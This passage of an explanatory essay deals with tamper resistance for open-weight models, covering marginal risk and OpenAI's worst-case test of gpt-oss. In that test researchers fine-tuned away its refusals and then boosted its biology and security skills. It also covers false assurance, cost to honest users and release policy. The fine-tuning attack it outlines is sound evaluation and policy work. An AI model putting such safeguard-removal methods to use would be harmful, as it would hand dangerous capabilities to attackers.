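marginal risk = risk after the release − risk without the release

If an equally capable, unprotected model is already available, releasing another model adds almost no risk, and tamper resistance can reduce that risk only slightly. A defense matters most for a model that gives attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere.

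OpenAI measured marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b instead of assuming its safeguards would hold. They imagined an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They simulated this attacker with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

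The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it performed as well as before on general benchmarks. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company wanted to answer before the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

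To judge whether the attacked gpt-oss reached High capability, Wallace and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. The attacked model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge and lower on the other three internal biology tests. On four further tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was weaker than o3 in computer security. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the attacked model did not reach High in either field.

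For the second question, they compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The results varied by test.

| Biology test | Attacked gpt-oss compared with the other open models |
|---|---|
| Practical (tacit) knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
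| Troubleshooting experiments | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The comparison probably exaggerates how far gpt-oss was ahead, because OpenAI did not attack the other open models in the same way and acknowledges that this underestimates what an attacker could do with them. On the other hand, the gpt-oss result is only the best that one team achieved, and a different attack might have produced a more capable model. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, though the tests with SecureBio provided some outside evidence. The findings describe the models of August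 2025, and the comparison would have to be repeated for each new release.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a standard for a whole industry, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores four points above the best open model so far, the last one is 40 points above the starting point, even though no single release looked like a large step. OpenAI's first question avoids this problem because High is a fixed level, whatever competitors release.

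### False assurance

A weak defense can do harm if people trust it. In the invented example, the defense deters 750 of the 1,000 people if the developer was going to release the weights anyway. But suppose the developer would have kept the weights private without a defense, and releases them only because the defense looks strong. Then 150 people who would not have had the model can attack it immediately, and the rest can use an unlocked copy as soon as someone shares one.

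*Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper on an online forum, shows how easily such trust can arise. It argues against giving up on safeguards because they are easy to remove, since research is making removal costlier. As evidence, it claims that TAR keeps refusals high after an attack. But TAR's own developers had found that, after fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded almost as often with TAR as with an ordinary model. A reader commented that the paper's talk of promising methods could make policymakers too optimistic, and the author agreed that it should say more clearly that nobody knows whether robust safeguards are possible.

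Developers can also have reasons to encourage such trust. Casper and colleagues warn of "safety washing" and think that without common tests for tampering, developers may be tempted to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards.

The best reply is to separate the defense from the release decision. A developer can add tamper resistance but release the weights only if the risk would be acceptable without it. The gpt-oss test took this approach by measuring the model after removing its refusals. It also showed that reducing the biology training data had achieved little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data was not reduced in this way. Without this comparison, the company might have counted the reduction as protection.

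This rule gives a developer no credit even for a defense that works. If someone found a durable defense, the rule would needlessly keep useful models off the market. For now that seems a small loss, given how many defenses have failed independent tests.

### The cost to everyone else

When a defense also slows honest users' work, they bear part of its cost. Suppose a lock raises the price of any fine-tuning run from $20 to $2,000, and without it people would have done 100,000 legitimate runs. If they all went ahead, they would pay an extra $198 million in total. Most would probably choose another model or give up, so the loss would mainly be work that never gets done. In return, the lock in the example delays 750 attackers by 20 days. People who only run or inspect a locked model avoid this cost, and a selective defense would also spare many of those who fine-tune it.

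Work on tamper resistance also uses money and researchers that could go to other measures. A developer might get more safety from filtering its training data or from releasing a model in stages and watching how people use it. Governments could spend the money on measures that work regardless of which model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Casper and colleagues concede that research on technical safeguards for open models may be a risky investment with limited reward and companies currently have little incentive to do it.

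They nevertheless think that several imperfect measures together can reduce risk substantially. This is plausible where one measure makes another harder to get around. If filtering means that an attack takes ten times as many steps, and a lock makes each step take ten times as much work, the attack takes a hundred times as much work. But an attacker who can easily remove the lock only has to overcome the filtering. Combining the measures also doesn't help against sharing, since one person who defeats both can publish the resulting model.

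### How release policies count partial protection

Few developers of open-weight models say that they use tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the model by tampering with it before release. Developers may do more than they publish, but outsiders can't credit them for defenses they don't describe.

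Guidance for developers does cover tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues compared four overviews of open-weight safeguards from 2024 and 2025. All four cover tamper-resistant training, and three, including one from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also cover tests for tampering. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should have safety measures that are robust enough under attacks such as fine-tuning, and should take into account how they release the model. The code doesn't specify how many fine-tuning steps or how much money an attack must require.

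Without such a number, "robust enough" could mean almost anything. A policy could ask developers to report what an attacker can achieve with $100, $10,000 and $1 million. A defense that raised the recovery cost from $20 to $2,000 would reduce what an attacker could achieve with $100, but not with the two larger budgets. Regulators could credit it for stopping people with very little money without treating it as protection against the attacker that OpenAI simulated, who could afford the $2,000 attack 500 times.
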